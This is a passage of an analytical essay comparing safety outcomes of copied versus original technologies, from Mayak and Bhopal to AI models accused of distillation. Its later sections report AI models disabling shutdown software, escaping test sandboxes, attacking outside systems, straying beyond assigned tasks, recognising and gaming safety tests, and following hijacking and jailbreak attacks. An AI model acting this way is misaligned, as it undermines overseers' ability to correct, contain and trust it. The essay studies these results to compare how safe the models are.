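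The theft explains little about the explosion itself. Soviet engineers had been running the plant for nine years by then, and a faulty cooling system on a waste tank is an ordinary industrial failure. The spies had given the whole industry an earlier start, perhaps by a year or two, and a design that gave its leaders the confidence to rush. Those leaders would probably have run a plutonium works in much the same way without the stolen information.

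### What Hanford was releasing

The idea that safety stayed behind in America assumes that American plants had much of it, and Hanford had some. Its operators dissolved the fuel by remote control behind thick concrete and put the most radioactive waste into underground tanks from the start, though many of the tanks later leaked. Nothing on record at Hanford matches the radiation sickness among Mayak's workers.

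People living near Hanford were much less well protected. In 1945, while the army was pressing for plutonium, the plant released more than half a million curies of radioactive iodine into the air, partly because it too dissolved fuel that had cooled only briefly. In December 1949 it deliberately released about 8,000 curies more by processing fuel that had cooled for only about 16 days. This experiment, known as the Green Run, was meant to test ways of detecting Soviet plutonium plants from the air. The public learned about these releases in 1986.

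In an interview published as Carnegie Council's *Plutopia* (2017), Brown says that both plants put waste into rivers, smokestacks, trenches and "reverse wells", holes for pouring liquid into the ground. She calls the results "disasters by design" because the releases were part of how the plants operated. At a Wilson Center event, she attributed the releases to pressure, poor communication and hopefulness, and did not treat the managers as villains. Physics World introduces her research as the story of "two Chernobyls' worth of radioactivity" released with hardly a complaint in over 40 years. Such totals are only a loose guide to harm because they combine substances that decay in days with others that last for decades.

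The Soviet bomb then led the United States to rush work at Hanford again. In January 1950, five months after the Soviet test, President Truman ordered work on a hydrogen bomb, and over the next few years the government built more reactors at Hanford. This supports the fourth premise of the theft argument, that the originator loses time for caution, although the Soviets would have forced the same choice a little later without any spies. The American and Soviet plants were also in the same race, though only the American one protected its own workers, so it is wrong to simply contrast a careful plant with a reckless copy.

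### A plant built from its owner's blueprints

On the night of 2 December 1984, a storage tank at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, released about 40 tons of gas, mainly methyl isocyanate, which is extremely toxic. The gas killed about 4,000 people almost at once by one common count, and some estimates of later deaths are above 16,000. An Indian company partly owned by Union Carbide of the United States operated the plant (Peterson, 2008, *Bhopal Plant Disaster*).

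Union Carbide's engineers worked from the blueprints of the company's own plant at Institute, West Virginia, when they designed the Bhopal plant in India, according to *Rethinking Bhopal*, so the design was not stolen. The National Academies' *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) also describes the two plants as similar. The Bhopal plant was smaller, and the Online Ethics Center's *Exportation of Risk* says its safety standards and maintenance were worse. Months before the leak, managers had switched off the refrigeration meant to keep the MIC cold. The flare tower that should have burned off escaping gas was out of service.

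The copy also departed from its design by using carbon steel where the approved standard called for stainless steel, according to AIChE (2024), the magazine of America's chemical engineers. Carbon steel encourages MIC to form solid deposits in the pipes, which workers could flush out with water. But water reacts violently with MIC, so the change in steel made necessary a cleaning method that brought the most dangerous contaminant closer to the tanks. The magazine found no valid argument for the change.

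Water got into the tank. Union Carbide says an employee put it there on purpose, while its critics blame negligence. Design World notes that both accounts involve a lax approach to safety, poor maintenance and undertrained staff. Sabotage would explain how the reaction started, but not why the containment equipment wasn't working.

The American original wasn't safe either. On 11 September 1984, less than three months before the disaster, Union Carbide's managers received a safety survey that listed major concerns about the MIC unit at Institute, according to *Rethinking Bhopal*. Bhopal's managers are not known to have seen it before the leak. After the disaster, officials said that nothing similar could happen in an advanced industrial country. In August 1985 the Institute plant leaked a different toxic chemical, which sent more than 100 people to hospital but killed nobody. In *Corporate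 Killing*, Jones (2016) uses this to argue that design and management policy caused the Bhopal disaster, rather than the backwardness of the country. It is a campaigning book, but the survey and the second leak support this argument.

Union Carbide was free to share its safety practices with its plant in Bhopal, India, and American inspectors reported serious hazards there in 1982. The plant's design transferred well enough, but the safety practices did not, because the people running the plant lacked the money, training or authority to act, and Union Carbide did not make them.

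### The signal that stayed green

China bought its first modern high-speed trains from foreign companies, including Japan's Kawasaki and Canada's Bombardier, under contracts that let Chinese factories learn to build them. On 23 July 2011 one of these trains ran into the back of another near Wenzhou and killed 40 people.

The official inquiry attributed the Wenzhou crash to flaws in signalling equipment designed by a Chinese research institute, though several commentators at the time took the crash as proof that China had copied technology it did not understand. Lightning had damaged the equipment at Wenzhou South station, and a signal that should have turned red stayed green, according to Railway Gazette. The inquiry found that the institute had no formal team for the project and had not tested the product thoroughly. Xin (2011), in *Wenzhou crash 'due to design failures'*, reports that the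 government held 54 people accountable. Railway Gazette adds that they included the former railway minister, whom the government had already dismissed over corruption charges.

The licensed trains therefore worked, and the Chinese signalling failed. A defender of the copying theory could plausibly answer that safety experience is hardest to acquire in signalling, and that imported designs helped China build so quickly that there was no time to test it. But in that case the cause was haste, and a country that had invented its own trains could have made the same mistake.

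The correction was quick. The railway ministry slowed its trains, halted new construction, recalled the faulty equipment and changed the controls on three lines, including the one where the trains had collided, according to China Daily's *Wenzhou train crash 'due to design failures'* (2011). The inquiry reported in December, later than promised, and Radio Free Asia's *Anger Over Crash Report* (2011) quotes Chinese internet users who thought the government was still avoiding responsibility. Even so, the government reluctantly published a report after five months, which is far more than the Urals villagers got in 32 years. The network has since grown to more than 40,000 kilometres, and no comparable collision has come to light.

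### Reactors with instructions

The transfer went well in France. In 1958 Westinghouse, the American electrical company, and French manufacturers set up a joint company, Framatome, to build Westinghouse's pressurised-water reactors in France under licence. French engineers trained with Westinghouse and worked to American codes for pressure vessels, which they later adapted into a French code. After the 1973 oil crisis the government ordered reactors rapidly, and France built 34 of one standard size, most within about ten years. It ended the licence in the early 1980s, once Framatome could design its own reactors.

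No French reactor of this type has melted its fuel. France's two fuel-melting accidents, at Saint-Laurent in 1969 and 1980, happened in gas-cooled reactors that French engineers had designed. This is only one country's record, and the American design may have been better. But it is evidence against the claims that a copy is always more dangerous than what the copier would have built alone and that haste is enough to cause a disaster.

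### Giving the locks away

The United States has also tried sharing safety technology without sharing the capability. A permissive action link stops anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without the right code. The early ones were little more than locks in the weapon's control and firing systems. Later versions require a code to decrypt the weapon's firing settings, and can make the weapon destroy itself without a nuclear explosion if someone tampers with it.

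In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the principle of these locks, but not their secret engineering, in a public speech in Michigan. American officials hoped that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar, since an unauthorised Soviet launch would be as bad for Americans as an authorised one. The Soviets did fit their own locks, though it isn't clear how much the speech influenced them. They had engineers who could turn the idea into a device, and they strongly wanted to stop their own officers from using the weapons without orders.

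It was harder to decide whether to share the locks with less experienced countries. In October 1999, a year and a half after Pakistan's first nuclear tests, its army overthrew the government. Carnegie Endowment (1999) warned that a future revolt there could involve nuclear arms, and described the locks and the "two-man rule", which requires two officers to act together to launch. Proposals to share the locks were already more than a decade old. Lewis (2007), who writes about arms control, counts a 1987 article by Dan Caldwell among the best arguments for sharing them.

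The dispute continued after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Atomic scientists wanted to share the technology, but the State Department ruled that doing so would be illegal under American law and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty forbids nuclear powers from helping any other state acquire nuclear weapons, and it does not recognise Pakistan as a nuclear power. The New York Times reported in November 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan guard its arsenal but had not given it the locks. Some officials feared that Pakistan would learn too much about American warheads from the locks. Pakistan suspected that American equipment might contain a hidden switch for disabling its bombs.

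Both worries grow as the safety device improves. A simple lock on a firing cable can be shared with another country without revealing much, but it is easy to cut off. A lock built into the workings of the warhead is very hard to remove, but somebody has to know how the warhead works to fit one. The safest device was therefore the hardest to share, which is relevant to arguments over publishing AI safety methods.

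### Haste, secrecy and distance from the original engineers

| Case | Pressure to hurry | When people at risk learned of the danger | Contact with the original engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayak | Extreme, from Stalin down | Decades later | None, only documents and spies |
| Hanford | Extreme in 1945, strong after 1949 | 1986, for the air releases | It was the original |
| Bhopal | Little; the plant was losing money | On the night of the leak | The American owner had inspected it |
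| Wenzhou | Strong | At once, and in an official report after five months | On the trains; the signals were Chinese |
| France | Strong | Not tested by a serious accident in the licensed reactors | Close, for over 20 years |

The worst nuclear case was rushed, but France also rushed, without comparable harm. The Bhopal disaster happened without haste, under pressure to spend less. Contact with the original engineers seems to help with technical problems such as corroding pipes, and the lack of it may have done serious harm at Mayak in the first year. Bhopal had that contact, but its hazards remained.

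The failure to pass on bad news was more consistent across the accidents. Mayak's doctors didn't know their patients' doses, people living around Hanford didn't know about the iodine, and Bhopal's residents weren't warned about the gas or told how to escape it. At Wenzhou, where the news did get out, the authorities fixed the faulty equipment within months. Theft makes this failure worse because a thief cannot ask the originator what went wrong or report a fault back, and has a reason to hide its own accidents, which may reveal what it took. But Hanford's operators kept quiet about their releases without having stolen anything, so weapons secrecy alone was enough to keep bad news from getting out.

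These histories fit the theft argument's third premise, that the copier doesn't supply its own safety, better than its second, that the originator's safety stays behind. At Mayak, the dose rule, animal tests and radiation experts were all available, but Soviet leaders, who were willing to expose even their own scientific director to radiation, chose to ignore them.

### Why so few cases can't settle it

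Only one of these cases is a theft, and Stalin's government was careless with human life in many industries that had copied nothing. So we cannot tell from Mayak alone how much a stolen design adds to such a government's recklessness.

Copied plants are also more likely to be written about if they have an accident. Suppose that 5 of every 100 copied plants have a disaster, and so do 5 of every 100 original ones. Someone who searches 100 copied plants for disasters will find five, each with a believable story about know-how the copiers lacked, even though copying made no difference. A useful comparison also needs the 95 that had no disaster, but few people write books about a pirated chemical process that has run safely for 40 years.

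Some well-known copies have been safe. India's patent law of 1970 let its drug companies copy medicines that foreign firms had patented, as long as they found another way to make them. By the early 2000s Indian firms were selling cheap copies of HIV drugs across Africa, though the originators had not consented and did not want to help. The copies were trustworthy because the World Health Organization checked the quality of many of them before aid agencies bought them, and it could keep a bad product off its approved list. Neither Mayak nor Bhopal had an outside tester with that power.

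## How the accused companies' models perform in safety tests

Since 2025 the American and British governments, a research group in Beijing and several security companies have published safety test results for models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). No international body keeps a list of approved AI models, as the World Health Organization does for medicines. The US agencies accuse all three companies of using American models' answers to build their own. If the third premise is right and copiers don't make their models as safe as the originals, these models should do worse than the American models under the same test conditions, but testers have seldom kept the conditions the same.

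### DeepSeek's results in 2025

In September 2025 the US testing centre CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports large differences in two security tests.

One test measured agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads while working for someone else, such as an email. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow the attacker's instructions. In a simulated office, the R1-0528 agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. The other test used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's refusals. R1-0528 then answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8%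 for the American models.

CAISI ran the models from weights on its own machines, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. That can hardly be true of GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose weights are secret. CAISI probably used those models through their developers' services, as it did in its 2026 tests, so filters that DeepSeek's models did not have may partly explain the 8% figure.

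Filters can explain only so much of the difference, because one of the American models, gpt-oss, presumably ran without them. If the 8% is a simple average over all four American models, gpt-oss answered at most 32% of the requests, and that only if the other three answered none. Even 32% is about a third of DeepSeek's rate.

CAISI is part of the US government, which competes with China. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used the results to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Bias alone is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 94 to 8, but the models tested are now more than a year old.

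### GLM-5.2 against American models with their filters on

CAISI (2026) measured only ability and cost when it next evaluated a DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, in spring 2026. Its fullest safety comparison since then is *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July. For the safety tests, CAISI ran Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the system safeguards that the public gets. It downloaded GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 and ran them with no added filters, as anyone hosting their own copy could.

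| Test | What CAISI did | How GLM-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious hacking requests | 30 requests with a stated harmful purpose, with and without a public jailbreak | Refused most of them either way |
| Writing software exploits | 10 long technical tasks of up to 300 turns | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | A private set, with and without a public jailbreak | Answered far more than the American models, but fewer than the other Chinese ones |
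| Hijacking, known attacks | The best of 31 published attacks | The attacks never succeeded |
| Hijacking, new attacks | An automated search for attacks suited to each model | Held out longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the American ones |

GLM-5.2 refused a hacker who announced a criminal purpose but helped one who presented the work as a technical exercise. Defenders also write exploits, to find out whether a flaw is serious, so refusing the second request would turn away legitimate users too, but the biology result is harder to excuse.

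Someone choosing between a downloaded GLM-5.2 and a Claude subscription can rely on these results, because the filters are part of what Anthropic sells. The results are less useful for judging whether Z.ai trained its model carelessly, because American developers can run separate biology filters and CAISI left those on. Without those filters, Opus 4.8 might have answered more of the questions, but CAISI did not publish that comparison.

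Of the three Chinese models, which were tested under the same conditions, GLM-5.2 refused the most biology questions and appeared the most resistant to jailbreaks. The US agencies accuse all three developers of distillation, so an accusation is a poor guide to how safe a company's model is.

### What the Kimi K3 assessment measured

UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, a day after the White House accused Moonshot of distilling the model from Claude. Most of it measures ability. The main test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, and scores how far it gets towards a working attack. The top result, arbitrary code execution, lets an attacker control the target. A second test, "The Last Ones", is an attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly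 20 hours. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the ExploitBench scores.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models, system safeguards off |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Full control of the target, out of 41 flaws | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

A lower score in this table means a model is less able to do harm, so on ability alone Kimi K3 is the less dangerous one. However, Moonshot's safeguards did not stop it from trying to build exploits or carry out the simulated attack.

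The assessment turned off the American models' system safeguards, so it compares ability fairly but can't show whether American filters would have stopped an attacker whom Moonshot's filters did not stop.

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best American models did so in six and seven of ten. If American filters stopped more than six of every seven attacks that would otherwise succeed, an outsider would have a better chance with Kimi K3. Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison, since one success in ten fits a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

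Recent Kimi models refuse nearly all plainly harmful requests when asked directly. K3.1 Pro, the October model, answered 0.3% of them in tests by Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), reported in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*. However, the three researchers also got past these refusals, as did the security firm Mindgard on earlier versions, Mint reports.

Mindgard says it wrote to Moonshot about its finding on 27 July and again about a week later, published a blog post on 12 September, and heard back only after the BBC asked Moonshot for comment, according to Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii au convins un IA chinez să le explice cum se fabrică*. Moonshot says that it welcomes outside testing and that its own evaluations generally find a high refusal rate for such requests.

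### Allowing shutdown and staying within the task

The most detailed public misalignment test of a Chinese model is by Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University. The group ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October 2026 and says DeepSeek gave it no money, free computing or special access.

According to *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the DeepSeek model did better than earlier V4 versions in several tests, including ones about blackmail and access to dangerous tools. But when warned that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. That fell to 2% when testers told it to allow the shutdown. In a long task, it also stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite being told not to interfere.

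The drop from 39% to 2% suggests that the model was mostly trying to finish its job and treating the shutdown as an obstacle. An operator who thinks to add one sentence to the instructions can remove most of the problem. American models have done similar things. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American non-profit, reported that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its own shutdown in 7 of 100 runs even after being instructed to allow it. The two tests were set up differently, so the 7% and 2% rates can't be used to rank the models.

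The accused companies' models also differ in how well they stay within an assigned task. In November the Israeli security firm A Security tested how well seven models found planted flaws in web applications, giving each model 100 leads in each of three runs. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found the most flaws, 93%. It also strayed outside its assigned lead most often, on at least 4.5% of leads, compared with under 2.5% for every other model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. That is about 14 of 300 leads, compared with 7 or fewer. GLM 5.3, from another accused company, strayed as little as the models from Google, xAI and OpenAI.

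Fangcun warned that DeepSeek's model often seemed to recognise that it was in a test. Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, had reported the same tendency in June. It tested models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu in fictional scenarios, first developed by Anthropic, that threaten a model's goals or continued operation. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that in a few months the Chinese models went from almost never recognising such tests to doing so nearly as often as the American ones. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80% on the same measure.

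When models can recognise tests, their results can show a difference that doesn't exist in real use or hide one that does. Suppose two models each misbehave in 40% of the situations they take to be real, and never in a situation they recognise as a test. If one recognises 80% of tests and the other 20%, the first will misbehave in 8% of tests and the second in 32%, although they would behave identically in real use. Some of the older findings against Chinese models may therefore reflect how seldom they recognised the tests, and some of DeepSeek's improvement since then may only reflect that it recognises them more often.

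### The originators' failures in 2026

Safety failures are not limited to copied models. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a hacking evaluation and attacked Hugging Face. METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. Hugging Face fended off the attack with considerable effort and, as The Decoder notes, with the help of open-weight models.

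At the end of that month Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations that its staff had set up wrongly, some as early as April. One of them, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency. Meta also reported that a model had escaped a test.

In August, the American firm Frontier Security said Kimi K3 had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed environment for testing software, from the British AI Security Institute. The model reached the internet through a configuration flaw and did no direct harm, according to OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), an automated summary in a database of AI incidents. Unlike the American models, it did not try to break into anyone else's systems, according to The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment,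 researchers say*, a Bloomberg report. Yaron Singer, the cybersecurity firm's chief executive, nevertheless concluded that Kimi K3 lacks guardrails and is "a very good hacking model". The British institute and Moonshot did not immediately comment.

Judged only by consequences, the originators have the worse record, but that doesn't show their models behave worse. Nobody has published the number of test runs behind the incidents, so incident rates can't be compared. OpenAI had more than a thousand agents in a single evaluation. A stronger model is also more likely to find a way out when somebody leaves one open, and an incident is recorded only if somebody notices and reports it. Even so, given this record, the originators can't serve as the safety standard for the copies' behaviour in autonomous work.

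### What gap remains

The accused companies' models are still easier to misuse than the best American ones. The gap is clearest on biology questions and in downloaded models run without filters. It is smaller than it was in 2025, at least if GLM-5.2 is representative. There is no comparable evidence of a gap in misalignment, since published tests and incidents show faults in both groups' models.

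Leading American models differ widely in how well they resist jailbreaks. FAR.AI, a research non-profit in California, ran the same automated attacks on four of them and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with weapons or hacking. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it reports that the cost varied more than a hundredfold. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up, while the other two could be broken at low cost. A Chinese developer whose model gives way to a jailbreak is therefore in the same position as some American developers, even though all four American companies are large and well funded.

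Members of Congress suspect that the tests miss a larger gap. A joint report released by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) on 20 November finds that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". This may be true because models can recognise tests, but American models can too, and an undetected difference is not yet evidence. Suspicious behaviour can also be accidental. According to Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5*, some of Alibaba's Qwen models contacted the company's servers without permission, but follow-up research suggests this was probably an accident.

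### Explanations other than copying

Even a real gap need not come from copying, and the companies that stand accused differ from OpenAI and Anthropic in several other ways.

The accused companies release their models' weights. Someone who downloads Kimi K3 can run it without Moonshot's filters, which would be true even if Moonshot had never obtained an answer from Claude. OpenAI's gpt-oss has the same weakness. Releasing the weights could by itself explain much of the biology gap that CAISI measured.

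The accused companies have less money than American developers. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, which has to cover chips and staff as well as safety testing, while American developers spend billions on training data alone. But the American models that did poorly in FAR.AI's test came from well-funded companies, so a lack of money can't fully explain weak safety results.

They may also have different priorities, and these can change. Moonshot said in October that it had removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training data and exercises to avoid releasing weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own hacking test, against 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions. Nobody has verified the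 figures, and K3.1 Pro was still better at hacking than K3. Colville puts it only a few points below Anthropic's Mythos 5 on one important benchmark. China had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools a week before the announcement, so Moonshot may have been thinking of regulators too. Whatever the motive, an accused company gave up some performance for a precaution of its own, which contradicts the third premise in its most general form.

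Laboratory experiments on distillation also suggest that copying is unlikely to be the main cause of weak safety. In Budathoki's experiments, ordinary fine-tuning often reduced safety about as much as distillation did. No loss came near the 86-point gap between R1-0528 and the American models in 2025, although that gap was measured under a jailbreak, which the experiments did not use. Between early 2025 and mid-2026, companies' alleged harvesting increased, but the best Chinese scores for resisting hijacking and jailbreaks improved. If copying were the main source of weak safety, we would expect those scores to fall, though the comparison is loose because the models come from different companies.

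Copying might be easier to detect from a model's weaknesses. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 is strong in general but weak at hacking because Moonshot trained it on Claude's answers. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so the training data would include few answers to them. If that is right, the filters made the copy less dangerous in the one area they covered, contrary to the claim that copying spreads capability without safety.

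Three other findings weaken the idea. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% on ExploitBench with its system safeguards off, only about 6 points above Kimi K3's later score, so Kimi K3 may not be unusually weak for a model that learned from Opus. The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in one and 24.4% in the other. CAISI also found that DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on tests that DeepSeek had not chosen to report. It matched American models about two months old on DeepSeek's chosen tests, but on CAISI's it matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old. This suggests that shortfalls on unfamiliar tests are common. Finally, K3.1 Pro improved at hacking three months later with less hacking data, which suggests that the gains came from Moonshot's own methods.

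### A comparison that would separate the causes

Tests of publicly available models could partly answer this question. A tester would group the models by whether US companies or agencies accuse the developer of distillation and by whether the developer releases the weights, then give them all the same requests with no filters running. Developers of the closed models would have to cooperate, as they did when CAISI measured hacking ability. The figures below are invented and show the number of harmful requests answered out of 100.

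| | Weights released | Weights kept private |
|---|---|---|
| Developer accused of distillation | 40 | 22 |
| Developer not accused | 30 | 12 |

Most published comparisons cover only the top-left and bottom-right cells of this table, so they would count the whole difference of 28 as an effect of copying. The difference down each column is 10, which is the effect of copying. The difference along each row is 18, which is the effect of whatever goes with open release, such as a developer's decision to train an open model less strictly. Real models exist for every cell. Alibaba has kept some of its largest Qwen models private, gpt-oss is an open model from an originator, and ByteDance, which reportedly bars its researchers from distilling rivals' models, would be a useful Chinese developer for the bottom row.

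The models should also match in ability. Otherwise a weak model may look safe because it can't follow the request, or careless because it can't tell that it is in a test. CAISI chose GPT-5.4 mini as the American model to compare with V4 Pro on cost because the two had similar overall scores (749 and 800 on its scale), and safety testers could pair models the same way.

This would still not prove that copying makes a model less safe. A company that breaks a rival's terms of service may also care less about safety, and that alone could explain the results. To separate the two explanations, a developer would have to train the same base model twice to about the same ability, once on a stronger model's answers and once on worked solutions from people or from the model's own successful attempts. The developer would then test both versions before and after identical safety training. If the distilled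 version refused fewer harmful requests before the safety training but caught up afterwards, copying would have done damage that any willing developer could repair. If it never caught up, Anthropic's claim would be much stronger than it is now.

Olmo 3 would be a good model for this test, because its developers publish their data and code and already use some distillation. The test would have to be larger than the ones governments have run. Distinguishing a model that answers 10% of harmful requests from one that answers 15% takes about 700 requests per model, at the usual standards of statistical confidence. CAISI's set of malicious hacking requests has 30, so a single answer moves the score by more than 3 percentage points.

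The testers would also need to change one thing at a time. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) took a promising approach by testing Kimi K3 with and without Moonshot's filter, alongside Claude, GPT-4o and DeepSeek models. But the version without the filter also ran on another company's servers with its reasoning switched off, so a difference between the two versions could come from any of the three changes.

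## Whether published safety research closes the gap

A copier can improve its model's results on safety tests without stealing anything, because developers and university groups have published papers on how to train refusals, test a model for deception and write a safety policy. A defender of the copiers can grant that the originator's safety measures aren't copied with the capability and still reject the third premise, since the copier can build its own from public sources. This reply is stronger for a large company's refusal training than for its testing and release decisions, and it fails for a criminal group.

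### What anyone can read and what stays private

The main training methods are public. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described learning from human feedback, in which developers train one model to predict which answers people prefer, then train another to give answers that the first rates highly. Anthropic published a variant in 2022, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles. In December 2025 OpenAI described a way to train for honesty, in which the model writes a separate "confession" after its answer and earns a reward for the confession only if it is accurate.

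Much of the testing software is free too. The UK's AI Security Institute gives away Inspect, a program for running evaluations. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, cites it in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). Companies also publish their safety frameworks, which typically cover thresholds, mitigations, governance and commitments to pause, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

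| Part of safety work | What anyone can get | What the originator usually keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and honesty | Papers on the training methods | Its own training examples, and which mixture of them worked |
| Filters | Papers, and small filter models from Meta and Alibaba | The filters that run on its own service |
| Testing | Test software, question sets and system cards | Its most dangerous questions and most of the transcripts |
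| Misuse | Occasional reports on banned accounts | Threat intelligence, such as how it recognises an attacker |
| Accidents | Accounts of the worst incidents | Records of faults and near misses |
| Security | General standards, such as RAND's levels | How it protects its own weights |

Less safety information is public than it appears. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models. More than 90% covered the technical categories, but often fewer than half covered the safety-critical ones.

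The originator has good reason to keep some of the right-hand column private, since anyone who knew a filter's exact rules could write requests that get past it. But rivals could learn from accident records without becoming more dangerous. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a Chinese-led report with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, MiniMax and Tencent, assessed how well 24 countries were prepared to govern advanced AI. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses.

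### What a reader has to know already

Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, two American scholars of business, explained in 1990 why companies get such different value from the same public knowledge. They called the difference absorptive capacity: a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and apply it commercially. A firm gains this ability mostly as a by-product of doing its own research in the area. Their model, first published in 1989, gives a firm's total knowledge as

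z = M + γ(θS + T)

Here M is the firm's own research, S is its competitors' research, θ is the share of S that becomes public, and T is knowledge from universities and other outsiders. Absorptive capacity, γ, is between 0 and 1 and rises with M. When a field is hard to learn, γ is lower and depends more on M.

As an invented example, suppose other developers have 100 units of safety knowledge and publish 60 of them, and universities publish another 40, so 100 units are public. A copier that has done 1 unit of safety research and can absorb 10% of the public research ends up with 11 units. A copier that has done 20 units and can absorb 70% ends up with 90. The second copier did only 19 more units of its own research but has 79 more units of knowledge, because it could absorb more of what was public.

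Cohen and Levinthal's evidence came from American manufacturers, which had a clear commercial motive to notice useful outside research. A developer looking for a faster training method has the same motive, but a developer that has never looked for deception in its models may see no reason to read a paper about it.

China has researchers who can understand this work. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a report by the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of advanced AI and traced a substantial portion of them to 11 research groups. Chinese researchers also build their own tests, such as *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation suite from institutes in Beijing. But absorptive capacity is specific to each organisation, so a strong university group doesn't help a developer that never consults it.

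### What one published method takes

Filtering dangerous material out of the pre-training data is a good test of the reply, because the research is public and the defence is unusually durable. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, recommend it to developers of open-weight models. Using the method on biology takes at least six steps, most of which no paper can do for the company:

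1. It has to start before pre-training. A company that builds on stolen weights, or on a base model that somebody else trained, has missed the moment and would have to train a new one.
2. It has to decide what to remove, which takes biologists who know which ordinary-looking topics bear on weapons. Tse and colleagues say that researchers have not yet established which training content produces which abilities.
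3. It has to adapt the filter to its own data. The simplest filter in O'Brien's experiments worked from a list of terms. An English list would miss most papers in Chinese, so a Chinese company would have to write and check a second one.
4. It has to remove nearly everything the filter catches, which OpenAI did not do for gpt-oss.
5. It has to check the result. O'Brien's team trained an unfiltered twin for comparison, which was affordable for a small model but would double the pre-training bill at the frontier. The company also has to attack its own model with further training, to find out whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden.
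6. It has to accept a product that may be worse at legitimate biology, and the delay that all this causes.

A company that did all six would still have a model that can use dangerous facts when someone supplies them, for example through a web search.

Published safety training can also backfire on a different model. Safety data made Tang and Yen's distilled Qwen model answer harmful requests more often. A team without good tests would miss this and release a less safe model than it started with, instead of switching to another method.

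Safety evaluation takes computing power, and *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a shortage of chips limits it in China, as well as training. Evaluations use the same machines developers need to train their next model, and the benefit of the next model is much easier to see.

### What Chinese developers have promised

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 20 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to publish frameworks explaining how they would stay below them. Three were Chinese: Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that none of the three had published a framework, and five of the other 17 companies hadn't either.

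In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed further commitments drawn up by a domestic industry alliance, which included testing their models for dangers and being open about their limits. According to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), the researcher Scott Singer saw this as "a surprising consensus" with American developers. The Project is warier because the Communist Party's political aims shape what "safety" means in China, where official standards cover political content as well as dangerous knowledge. A company can therefore use published refusal methods skilfully while putting much of the effort into teaching its model to avoid questions about Tiananmen.

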